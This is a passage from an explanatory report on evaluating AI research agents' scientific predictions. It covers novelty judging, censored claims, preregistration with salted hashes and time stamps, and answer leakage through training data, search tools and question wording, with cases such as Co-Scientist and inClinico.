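If the judges agree on 96% of pairs, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these judges disagree a good deal about which pairs are hits. The team should report both the percentage agreement and kappa.

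### New compared with what?

Testers often want to know whether a claim was new as well as right. Whether it counts as new depends on which papers they compare it with. For example, *DeepQuest* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Alzheimer's research that takes open questions from review articles, turns them into hypotheses and tests these on existing patient data. A model then compares each finding with a fixed collection of papers and gives it one of three labels. A *rediscovery* agrees with published evidence and adds nothing. An *extension* adds something to a known relationship, such as a time pattern or a difference between groups of patients. A *candidate new discovery* has no direct precedent among the papers that the search retrieved.

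The researchers judged the same 42 hypotheses against a corpus of 200 studies and against one of 4,604 articles. They also repeated the first comparison with a different judge.

| Corpus and judge | New | Extension | Rediscovery | No finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 studies, GPT-5.6-luna | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 4,604 articles, GPT-5.6-luna | 13 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 studies, Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

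The larger corpus removed seven of the twenty new discoveries, and changing the judge added thirteen. A count of new discoveries therefore means little unless the report names both the corpus and the judge.

Even the larger corpus is small for this purpose. All 200 studies appeared after 16 February 2026, the reported knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.6, and the 4,604 articles date from 2024 to 2026, so a finding that repeated a 2015 paper could still count as new. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the label does not rule out precedents in the wider literature. Their main figure, a "scientific finding rate" of 95%, is the same in all three rows because it counts all three labels, so an agent that only rediscovered known facts could score just as high.

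Testers need two corpora, one to check whether a claim was new and one to check whether it came true. The first should contain everything published before the agent made the claim, as far back as the databases go, and a match there counts against the claim's novelty. A match may mean the claim came true only if it is in the second corpus, which should be limited to work published afterwards.

### Claims that nobody has tested

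Like CAFA, the tests by Jiang and by Tao and colleagues penalise untested claims that may be true, as both papers acknowledge. Whether a claim gets tested depends partly on what scientists choose to pursue. The scientists who answered Bao and colleagues were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was novel. An agent with unusual ideas will therefore probably have more untested claims than one that stays close to what laboratories already do.

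Even when someone tests a claim, the result may be published late or not at all. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication*, a long-term study of clinical trials, found that researchers publish negative results less often and later than positive ones. A 2014 review, *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees*, describes a group of studies in which the median time to publication was 25 months for positive results and 38.5 months for negative ones. The delay may not be universal. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* looked at Swedish studies and found average times to publication of 61 months for significant findings and 70 months for the rest, a difference it did not find statistically significant.

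Where negative results take longer to publish, a short horizon inflates the measured success rate of an agent that predicts effects. Suppose laboratories test forty of its claims and find twenty right and twenty wrong. By the horizon, they have published 60% of the confirmations and 30% of the refutations. The judges then see twelve confirmed claims and six refuted ones, a success rate of 67% when the true rate is 50%. For claims of no effect, a short horizon lowers the measured rate instead, because the results that confirm them are published later.

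Many results of both kinds also remain unpublished at the horizon. According to the 2014 review, about 7% of studies had been published two years after ethics committee approval, about 30% after five years and 55% after six. A claim that needs a new clinical study will therefore almost always still be open at a two-year horizon.

Statisticians call it *censoring* when an observer knows only that an event had not happened by a certain date. Jiang and colleagues faced this in a study of when 405 people became clinically impaired. At their last visit, 307 were still unimpaired, so any onset would come later. Another 41 became impaired at an unknown time between two visits, and 57 were already impaired at their first assessment. Claims fall into the same groups. Most are still open at the horizon, and a team that searches once a year knows only the year in which a result appeared. If the first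 search finds a confirming paper, the team should check whether it came out before registration.

Censored claims still carry information, because the team knows how many there are and how long it has watched them. Suppose the team registers forty claims in January 2027 and forty more in January 2028. Each batch has four claims confirmed and two refuted in its first year, and the first batch has another four confirmed in its second year. At the end of 2028 the raw count is 12 confirmed out of 80, or 15%, but the second batch has had only one year. The first batch reached 8 out of 40, or 20%, over two years, which is the better estimate of what to expect from both batches over that period.

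*Truncation* is worse, because claims without a result never enter the data. This happens when someone collects published cases in which an AI's prediction came true. If confirmations of a hundred claims arrive evenly over ten years, a collector will find about twenty successes after two years, with an average wait of one year. The collector may conclude that the AI is always right and a year ahead of the field, although the average wait for all hundred will be five years. A team that had registered the claims would see the same twenty successes but also know about the other eighty claims.

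Even a careful test can include a statistic affected by truncation. Tao and colleagues report that their system's successful hypotheses preceded the matching papers by an average of 404 days, with a range of 66 to 757. This average covers only hypotheses that already had a match when the researchers searched, so it partly reflects how long they had waited and is weak evidence of how far ahead the system can predict.

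Reporting confirmed, refuted and untested claims separately remedies censoring. The table does this for the liver-scarring example, assuming that published results also refuted six of the comparison claims.

| | Agent's claims | Comparison claims |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 40 | 40 |
| Confirmed | 6 | 4 |
| Refuted | 9 | 6 |
| Untested | 25 | 30 |
| Confirmed, as a share of all | 15% | 10% |
| Confirmed, as a share of those tested | 40% | 40% |

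Partial and inconclusive results would get rows of their own. The share of the agent's claims that are true could be anywhere from 15%, if all 25 untested claims are false, to 78%, if all of them are true. The agent's hit rate was 15%, against 10% for the random draw, but when laboratories tested a claim, the agent was right no more often than the random draw. Its extra hits came from choosing questions that laboratories went on to study, which is a useful skill in a research agent but a different one from predicting the answers.

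## Fixing the claims in advance: preregistration and time stamps

Precise claims and strict judging rules do little good if the team can change them once results appear. If the liver-scarring team had registered only its forty claims, it could still have written a weak set of comparison claims two years later, or left out the runs that produced worse ideas. The table lists what a team should fix before the first result appears, and what it could do later if it didn't.

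| What to freeze | What the team could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Every claim, with its probability and horizon | Drop the failures, or raise the probability of a claim that is doing well |
| Exact model version | Credit the hits to a newer product, or hide that the training data already covered some results |
| Prompts and any files given to the agent | Conceal a hint about the answer |
| Harness, including search tools | Conceal a person who filtered the ideas, or a search that reached leaked results |
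| Sampling settings, which control how random the output is | Present an unusual output as the agent's normal behaviour |
| Number of runs, and the rule for choosing among them | Run the agent a hundred times and keep the set that staff like best |
| Corpus: databases, dates and search terms | Search harder for papers that confirm the claims than for papers that refute them |
| Judging rules, including those for partial matches | Loosen the rules until a near miss counts |
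| Comparison claims | Write ones that are easy to beat |
| Analysis: scores, exclusions and treatment of untested claims | Calculate five scores and report the most flattering |

Most of these items are text or code that fits in one folder. The model is harder to freeze, because a company that offers it online can change it without renaming it, and the same prompt can give different output each time. The team should therefore keep the raw logs of every run, including runs whose claims it did not register. An auditor can then compare the number of logs with the model provider's bills to check whether any logs are missing.

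### Sealing claims without revealing them

The team can publish the folder. If it wants to keep the claims secret until the results are in, it can publish a *cryptographic hash* of them instead. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Todd, who developed the time-stamping service OpenTimestamps, explains that different files with the same hash exist, but finding a pair is probably physically impossible. The team can therefore publish the hash now and the file later, and anyone can check that they match.

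A hash alone doesn't keep a short claim secret. If every claim follows the same template, a curious rival can write out all the possible versions and hash each one. With 300 enzymes, two directions, four effect sizes and 99 probabilities there are 237,600 versions, which a laptop can hash in about a second. The remedy is a *salt*, a long random string that the team adds to each claim before hashing:

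*hash* = SHA-256(*salt* followed by *claim*)

With a salt of 256 random bits, the rival would have to guess both the salt and the claim, which is practically impossible. The team must store every salt and the exact text of every claim, because it can't show that a claim matches its hash if the salt is lost or even a line break has changed.

To commit to all forty claims at once, the team builds a *hash tree*. It hashes each salted claim, joins the forty hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves twenty. Repeating this gives ten, five, three, two and then one hash, called the root. When the number is odd, the last hash moves up a level unpaired. Changing any claim would change the root, so the team needs to publish only the root. When the mouse experiment on enzyme E appears in May 2028, the team can open claim 17 by publishing its text, its salt and the six other hashes needed to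 recalculate the root. The other 39 claims stay secret.

Readers can't tell from the root how many claims the tree holds, so the team should also state the number in plain text. People with unpublished results can seal their answers too, as the First Proof mathematicians did with encryption.

### Proving the date

The team still has to prove when it published the root. Posting it on a blog or social media isn't enough because, as the writer Gwern points out, somebody then has to prove the date of the post. There are three common solutions.

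*RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies a protocol for trusted time-stamping authorities. The team sends the root to an authority, which returns a digitally signed token that ties the root to a time. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (Fassbender) notes that the token's security depends on the authority keeping its private key secret and staying in operation. Someone who stole the key could backdate a token.

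OpenTimestamps relies instead on Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The service combines many users' hashes in one tree and writes its root into a Bitcoin transaction, which makes each stamp free. Todd estimates that the recorded time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough for a claim about 2028, but not for a result due the same afternoon. According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, the claims also stay private because the browser calculates the hash on the user's own computer.

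The third option is a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which stores the readable text along with the date. A team can keep a registration private for up to four years (OSF help page *Submit Your Draft Registration*). Nobody at OSF checks the content. If the team doesn't respond to the approval email, the system approves the registration after 48 hours (*Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*). Teams should put their claims in an attached file, because they can later update their form answers but not the files they originally submitted (*Registration Files*).

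The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* announces that from 16 November 2026 users can no longer create projects, which are the part of OSF that stores files. Preregistration continues, but teams will need another repository for large logs and code. They can put the hash of those files in the registration so that nobody can swap them later unnoticed.

### Sealing many sets and opening the best

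A time stamp proves that a text existed by a certain time, but not that the agent wrote it or that the team stamped nothing else. In Todd's example, someone wants to prove what a colleague wrote in a chat a year ago. A stamped log would not settle this, because a person who foresaw the dispute could have stamped two conflicting logs.

The same trick works for predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A dishonest team can write out all of them, seal each one, wait for the results, and then open the one set with ten correct answers. The hash and the date are genuine, but the forecast required no skill. This takes little effort, since a single hash tree can hold all 1,024 sets. A less blatant form is probably more common, where a company seals forecasts from twenty versions of its agent and later mentions only the best.

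The remedy is a public register that requires every set of claims to be opened. Each entry should show in plain text who made the claims, how many there are and when they will become public. The register has to hold the claims themselves, because nobody can recover them from a hash if the team refuses to cooperate. On the opening date, the register publishes everything, whatever the results, and any claim the team withheld counts as a miss.

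The Center for Open Science's *Important Update to Registrations on OSF* announced that from 8 June 2015 every new registration would become public, either immediately or when its embargo ended. But if a team uploads only a hash, only the hash becomes public, and a team can still register other sets of claims under a second account or on another site. Whoever will rely on the test can close the second gap by agreeing with the team beforehand on one registry entry and ignoring all others. CASP's limit on models per team serves the same purpose.

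### Whether to publish or seal

Publishing the claims immediately makes cheating harder, because anyone can count them from the first day. It also gets useful ideas to laboratories sooner. But a published prediction can prompt the experiment that confirms it. Suppose publication had led laboratories to test 30 of the liver-scarring claims instead of 15, and the same 40% had come true. The agent would have twelve hits instead of six from the same claims. If the comparison claims had stayed secret and had four hits, the agent would look three times as good as a random draw.

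Publicity can also change the share of tested claims that turn out to be true, though less strongly. Laboratories may choose predictions that already look likely, or analyse their data in a prediction's favour because they hope to confirm it. Publishing the agent's claims and the comparison claims in the same format and in mixed order gives both sets the same exposure, provided readers cannot tell them apart.

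Sealing a claim could delay a good idea for a treatment by years. A team with enough claims can publish a random half and seal the rest. If laboratories test the published half more often, the difference estimates how much publicity affects which claims get tested. There is little reason to seal a forecast about an experiment already under way, such as a running clinical trial, because publishing the forecast cannot prompt the experiment.

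### What preregistration changed in human research

The best-known evidence that preregistration changes results comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so almost half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

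Kaplan and Irvin rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective old ones rather than with placebos. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). But they say their data cannot show that registration caused the decline, since much else changed around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The registrations were also later than the word "preregistered" suggests. The three ALLHAT trials of blood pressure and cholesterol drugs began in 1993, four years before the law that created the registry. Registering them before publication could still limit what the researchers reported, but it is a much weaker safeguard than fixing a plan before any data exist.

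*Registered reports* apply a stricter rule. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study, whatever the results, before the researchers collect data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. This gap has at least two causes, because the format limits flexible analysis and also gets failures into print. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

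Parapsychology is a useful check because most scientists expect its effects not to exist. Wiseman and Watt (*Study preregistration*, 2026) found significant results in 16% of the studies on one of the field's registries, compared with 46.6% of unregistered experiments published over the same period. If there are no real effects, a single test at the usual threshold should give a significant result about 5% of the time, so even 16% suggests that some flexibility or selective reporting remained.

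Some matched comparisons in psychology, however, have found no difference in how often preregistered and other studies report positive results. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, concludes that the benefit depends on how strict the plans are and whether researchers follow them. In research he reviews, about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report every hypothesis in their plans, and only one study in a sample of 27 disclosed all its departures from the plan. Whoever checks an agent's score should therefore compare the final report with the registration line by line. If the team has to change a rule, it should time-stamp the change and its reasons, and report the score under both the old and the new rule.

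Maziarz also describes "pre-hacking", in which researchers choose a design likely to give a novel result and then preregister it. A team testing an agent could try several judging rules on old claims and register the most lenient, and nothing in the registration would look wrong. The best protection is to have someone outside the team write the rules.

### Insilico's forecasts of clinical trials

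Insilico Medicine, which develops drugs with AI, has published dated forecasts from its system inClinico. The system estimates whether a drug will advance from a phase 2 trial, which tests whether it works in a moderate number of patients, to the larger phase 3. Borfitz (2023), in *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem*, reports that the company deposited its first date-stamped forecasts in 2016. In 2022 it published forecasts for more than 40 phase 2 trials run by small and medium-sized biotechnology companies. Of the 14 trials with results, inClinico had predicted 11 (79%) correctly.

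This was a live test with public claims, so Insilico could not rewrite a forecast later. The judging is less convincing, because the company sells inClinico to drug makers and investors, and its own staff made the forecasts and reported the score. Borfitz writes that they judged success "based on the stock price". Buntz (2023), in *New AI tool InClinico predicts clinical trial outcomes with 79% accuracy*, interviewed the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who listed three criteria: the trial's results on efficacy and safety, the decision to proceed to phase 3, and a brief rise in the share price. These can conflict, as when a drug works but investors had hoped for more. Zhavoronkov also spoke of 17 trials rather than 14. No whole number of correct forecasts out of 17 gives 79%, so three trials probably went unscored, but neither article explains why.

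Even if the count is right, 14 trials is a small sample. Zhavoronkov said that about 60% of phase 2 trials fail. At that rate, a rule that always predicts failure would get 11 or more of 14 right about one time in eight. The 14 may also be unrepresentative, because companies often publish no results or mention them only in quarterly filings, and they have more reason to do so when a trial fails. Insilico reports a 35% return over nine months on a virtual portfolio built on the forecasts, but that return depends on the same trials, so it is not independent evidence.

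The company's other headline figure, 0.88, comes from a replayed test in which Insilico trained the system on trials from 1995 to 2017 and tested it on outcomes from 2018 to 2021. It means that the system scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 88% of the time. For drugs that work in a new way, the figure fell to about 0.72. Insilico had also published forecasts for trials by Novartis and Roche and run a pilot with a large drug company, so a full record would include these along with the 14 trials.

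WisPaper's *CT Open* (2026) describes a newer project, a platform whose organisers hold four rounds a year in which AI systems forecast the outcomes of clinical trials. The organisers first screen out trials whose results are already public. Because developers send them every forecast before the results appear, they can also count how many each team submitted, whereas Insilico's readers have to work that out from preprints spread over several years.

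## Keeping the answers from the model and measuring what leaks

A time stamp proves when an agent made a claim, but not what the agent had already seen. Answers can leak through training data, search results, earlier papers, the wording of the question or the person running the test. Testers can block some of these leaks, but they have to estimate how much the others added to the score.

### Training data from after the cutoff

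Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, but they do not promise that the model has seen nothing later. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date may cover only the main body of training text, while the user feedback developers collect afterwards can contain later information.

Paleka and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2024 version has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and when a user asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no meeting. When an added instruction gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may have been a guess, since in October the press had already discussed a possible visit. Either way, testers cannot rely on a model's denial, because one line of instructions changed it.

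A company's standing instructions, which it places before every conversation, can also leak answers to the model. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. Scoring only results that appeared after the model's release avoids most leaks from training, but a company can edit its standing instructions at any time. Testers should therefore use the model through its programming interface, write all the instructions themselves and keep a copy.

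### Search tools that return the future

In a replayed test, the agent usually needs a search tool that returns only pages from before the chosen date. Ordinary search engines' date filters don't do this reliably. Site owners update pages without changing the date, sidebars and comments show current news, and the engine may not have a record of when a page first appeared. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize.

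A search engine can reveal later events even when every page it returns dates from before the cutoff, because it has learned from later text and clicks which old pages matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the results included an article on how the Electoral College works, which became relevant to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

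Scientific search tools have the same problem if they rank papers by citations. An obscure 2023 paper that turned out to be right may have hundreds of citations by 2026, so a tool simulating a 2023 search will put it at the top of the list. Preprints are another risk because a revised version can include new results while the record still shows the original date.

Some testers have a model read each page and discard any that mention later events. This catches obvious leaks but can make the test too easy. Suppose a page reported that a drug looked promising, and its owner updated it after the drug failed. Discarding the page removes the leak, but it also removes the original misleading report, which a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

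A frozen copy of the literature, saved on or before the replay date, is safer. If there isn't one, testers can restrict the agent to sources with dependable dates. To rank papers, Paleka and colleagues suggest using either a simple method based on word counts or a language model from before the replay date. Both will probably find fewer useful papers, so an agent's score may fall for reasons unrelated to leakage. Testers should therefore use the same search tool when comparing results that rely on literature searches.

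### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues compare a replayed test to being questioned by a time traveller from 2035 who already knows the answers. If the traveller asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, you can safely say yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that the answer was no.

Testers leak some answers when they take old questions and keep only the ones that already have an answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If a test run in 2025 includes that question because it already has an answer, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. This flaw affected at least 3.8% of the questions in a forecasting benchmark by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% in another dataset.

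The same can happen with scientific claims. Suppose testers in December 2026 replay a set of claims such as "by 2030, a trial will show that this drug slows Parkinson's disease", and score those already settled. A claim like this can come true early but cannot fail before 2030, so every settled claim would be true, and an agent that gives every claim a probability of 100% would get a perfect score. Testers can prevent this by including a question only if they could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the day of scoring.

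Questions that testers write after the event leak answers in a less obvious way. Dai and colleagues generated questions from news reports, including whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. The benchmark also includes altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

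A question based on a finished paper can be just as revealing. "Does blocking enzyme E reduce scarring in female mice on a high-fat diet?" suggests that somebody found an effect in exactly those mice. Testers can measure this leak by giving the questions to a simple program trained only on the wording of other questions and their answers. If the program does clearly better than it would by always choosing the more common answer, the questions should be reworded.

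Some questions never enter such a test. Journalists write little about a company after it closes, so a program that uses the news is unlikely to generate a question about the company's next quarterly revenue, even though "zero" would be a valid answer. Abandoned research projects also leave few papers, which adds to the literature's bias towards positive results.

### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

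Even a perfect date filter lets through earlier papers that contain most of the answer. In José Penadés's 2024 test of Google's Co-Scientist, the agent's top-ranked explanation matched a finding his group had not yet published. The match is less impressive if the group's earlier papers already contained much of the answer.

The finding concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria, so most phages can infect only a narrow range of hosts. Phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, are stretches of DNA in bacterial genomes that use phages to travel to new cells. One family, the capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs), makes its own heads but no tails. The group wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had got into very different species. It discovered that bacteria release the heads without tails, and that the heads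 then pick up loose tails from various phages, with the tail determining which species the cf-PICI can enter.

Much of this was already in print. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), a study from Penadés's group, had shown that a cf-PICI needs only the tail from a phage particle. When the researchers disabled the phage's tail genes, the element stopped spreading. They also found cf-PICIs in many bacterial genera and suggested that the elements either had an exceptionally broad host range or were very old. Co-Scientist received this paper as input, according to Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article.

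The table divides the answer into parts. Its last column draws on *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa.

| Part of the answer | Already published? | Co-Scientist's output |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own heads and need a phage's tail | Yes, in 2023 | Used it |
| The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter | Yes, long known | Used it |
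| One cf-PICI can use tails from different phages | Partly: two phages could carry the same element in *E. coli* | Proposed it as the reason for the wide spread |
| Cells release heads without tails, which join tails outside the cell | No | Missing |
| Two proteins, the adaptor and the connector, determine which tails fit | No | Suggested studying both |

Costa is confident that the agent never saw the manuscript, because the group had kept it secret while preparing a patent application. Penadés says the group gave the same input to other AI systems and none found the answer. He thinks his team missed it for years because they assumed that only complete particles, with a head and a tail, leave an infected cell. He regards Co-Scientist's freedom from this assumption as the main advantage of such systems.

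He also says that the agent supplied only "the final picture", without many of the new ideas in the group's paper, and that its reply was useless when he asked how the mechanism would work. He calls the case lucky for both Google and his team, because all the necessary pieces were available and the agent only had to connect them.

Critics put more weight on the 2023 paper. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) quotes David Gerard, who objects that the paper contained a version of the hypothesis and that the BBC's coverage did not mention it. Gerard objects similarly to Co-Scientist's work on liver scarring, saying researchers had already studied the drugs for that purpose. If he is right, Gary Peltz's experiment shows that the agent can choose well from the literature, but not that it found new treatments.

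Google presents the case more favourably. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write that the agent reached the hypothesis independently and with "only minimal background information". The input may well have been short, but that description is misleading if the input included a paper whose title states that cf-PICIs steal phage tails.

The case is good evidence that an agent can combine published findings into a correct hypothesis that specialists had overlooked. Nothing suggests that the manuscript leaked, and the other systems' failure suggests that the step was not trivial. But it was one step, and the 2023 paper had brought the agent close to it. The agent's poor reply about the mechanism makes it more likely that it missed the difficulty than that it reasoned its way past the specialists' assumption. The match is not evidence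 that Co-Scientist could have reached the finding without the group's earlier work.

Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that other hypotheses among the agent's top five also opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Following one of them, the group has begun to study whether cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another.

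Giving the agent the 2023 paper was fair, because a human scientist could have read it too, but it makes a match weaker evidence, and testers can measure how much weaker. Before the test, the person who holds the result should divide the answer into parts and mark which are already published, so that the judges give credit only for the rest. Testers can also run the agent with and without the closest papers, and give those papers to several specialists who don't know the result. If half the specialists include the idea of different tails among their first five suggestions, the agent's match means little. Testers have to make this comparison before publication, because specialists who haven't heard the answer are hard to find afterwards.

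### Operators who know the result

Co-Scientist is meant to work with a scientist who refines the goal, suggests ideas and comments on the output. According to Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, experts took part in all three of its biomedical validations. Expert involvement is sensible in research but risky in a test, because any message from someone who knows the answer can contain a hint. A message such as "Consider what happens outside the cell" would have given Co-Scientist the part it missed. An agent can learn that its first answer was wrong even from "try again".

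In Penadés's test, the matching hypothesis was in the first set of five, which came before he challenged the agent about the mechanism. Only his original question and the material supplied with it could have steered the agent toward that hypothesis.

The safest arrangement is to divide the work among three people. The holder of the result writes the question. A specialist who doesn't know the result tries to guess the answer from the question's wording. A third person, who also doesn't know the result, then runs the agent with a fixed number of attempts and no follow-up messages, and saves the full log. If the model runs on a company's servers, the team should also turn off any setting that lets the company train on the team's messages. Otherwise the question could end up in the next model's training data.

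### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

Testers cannot be sure they have prevented every leak, so they also look for signs of leakage in the scores. They usually compare a model's performance on questions settled before its training cutoff with its performance on later ones. If the model does worse on the later questions, they conclude that it had memorised some of the earlier answers.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that models can fail this check without having memorised anything. They used questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about real events, and scored each forecast by its squared error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. To adjust for question difficulty, they subtracted each model's error from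 the human crowd's error on the same question.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models, each only on questions settled at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, and split those questions into an earlier and a later half. By those cutoffs, no model could have memorised an outcome from either half, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier one, by as much as 0.061. The gaps collapsed together when all five models were scored on the same range of dates. Although stated cutoffs are unreliable in general, this supports Zhang and Stadie's view that these were accurate enough, and that the gaps did not come from training on later data.

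They attribute the gaps to recency, meaning legitimate information that is more useful for questions closer to the cutoff. Training data up to June 2026 includes the trials under way that month and the ideas gaining support. This helps a model a lot in predicting a result from August 2026 and much less in predicting one from December 2027. Its error is therefore higher for later results even if nothing has leaked.

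Leakage also lowers the error on earlier questions, and no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two. Zhang and Stadie prove this by writing the observed error as a difference:

*observed error* = *honest error* − *leakage*

The honest error is the error the model would have made using only legitimate information. After the training cutoff, there is no leakage from training, so the observed error is the honest error. Before the cutoff, we can observe only the honest error minus the reduction caused by leakage.

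Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. Without leakage, its error might have been 0.20 in both periods, in which case leakage lowered the earlier error by 0.05. Nothing may have leaked, and the model may just have had more background information about the earlier period. Or the earlier questions may have been harder, so that its error on them would have been 0.30 without leakage, and leakage halved it. All three explanations produce the same scores. Since a squared error can't exceed 1, we can conclude from the scores alone only that leakage lowered the earlier error by somewhere between 0 and 0.85. Adding thousands of questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not narrow that range.

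A model can score equally well on questions from before and after its cutoff even if answers have leaked, because the earlier questions may have been harder. Testers therefore need information from outside the replayed test to measure leakage.

### What a partial leak is worth

A model rarely remembers an outcome word for word. More often it has read something related, which moves its forecast part of the way towards the truth. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a weight *w* between 0 (no leak) and 1 (the model knows the answer):

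*leaked forecast* = (1 − *w*) × *honest forecast* + *w* × *outcome*

The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of (1 − *w*), so the squared error shrinks by (1 − *w*)². The leak therefore removes a share of 1 − (1 − *w*)² from the error, which is the same as *w* × (2 − *w*):

*reduction in error* = *honest error* × *w* × (2 − *w*)

Suppose that, without leaked information, the model would have given a probability of 0.6 to an event that happens. Its squared error would be 0.4² = 0.16. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.2² = 0.04. This reduction of 0.12 is 75% of what the model would have gained by knowing the answer outright. Even at *w* = 0.3 the share is 51%, so faint traces of an answer can distort a score considerably.

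The formula also shows which questions to worry about. The table applies the same half-strength leak to three events that happened.

| Honest forecast | Honest error | Forecast with leak | Error with leak | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.975 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A leak makes little difference when the model would have predicted the outcome anyway, but it makes a large difference when the outcome was a surprise. Surprising scientific results also get more coverage, so the training data probably contain more about them. Testers should therefore check an agent's most impressive successes in a replayed test for leaks first.

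Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by creating leakage on purpose. They further trained two copies of the language model Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's reports stated the outcomes. The other copy trained on the same reports without the outcomes, so it gained the same recent knowledge but not the answers.

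The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. With no reports, the two copies scored almost the same. One report lowered the error by about 0.01, sixteen lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. With 64 reports, the reduction was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth. The formula predicted the reduction reasonably well except on the hardest questions, where its prediction was too high. The experiment covers one model and a light form of additional training, so the exact amounts may not apply to other models or forms of training. The formula assumes that leaked information points towards the truth, which an early and mistaken news report would not do.

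### Two ways to measure the leak

The first method, *regression discontinuity*, looks for a jump in error at the training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge gradually becomes less useful as questions move further into the future, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. Suppose a model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.14 over the three months before its cutoff, is 0.19 just after it and then rises slowly to 0.21. The slow rise on both sides comes from the model's knowledge going out of date, and the jump of 0.05 comes from leakage.

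The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. It can be too small because some outcomes are practically certain weeks before they become official, and because the training data contain little about the final weeks before the cutoff, which people are still writing about. It can also be too large. In the experiment with two copies, the jump was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other, but the true average reduction on the questions the first copy had read about was only 0.024. In most of the invented reports, the event did not happen, so the first copy leaned towards "no" and did worse on questions after the cutoff.

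The second method compares the model with a clean control, a model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes, often an earlier version from the same developer. The calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in each model's error. The numbers here are invented.

| | Error before the tested model's cutoff | Error after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
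| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

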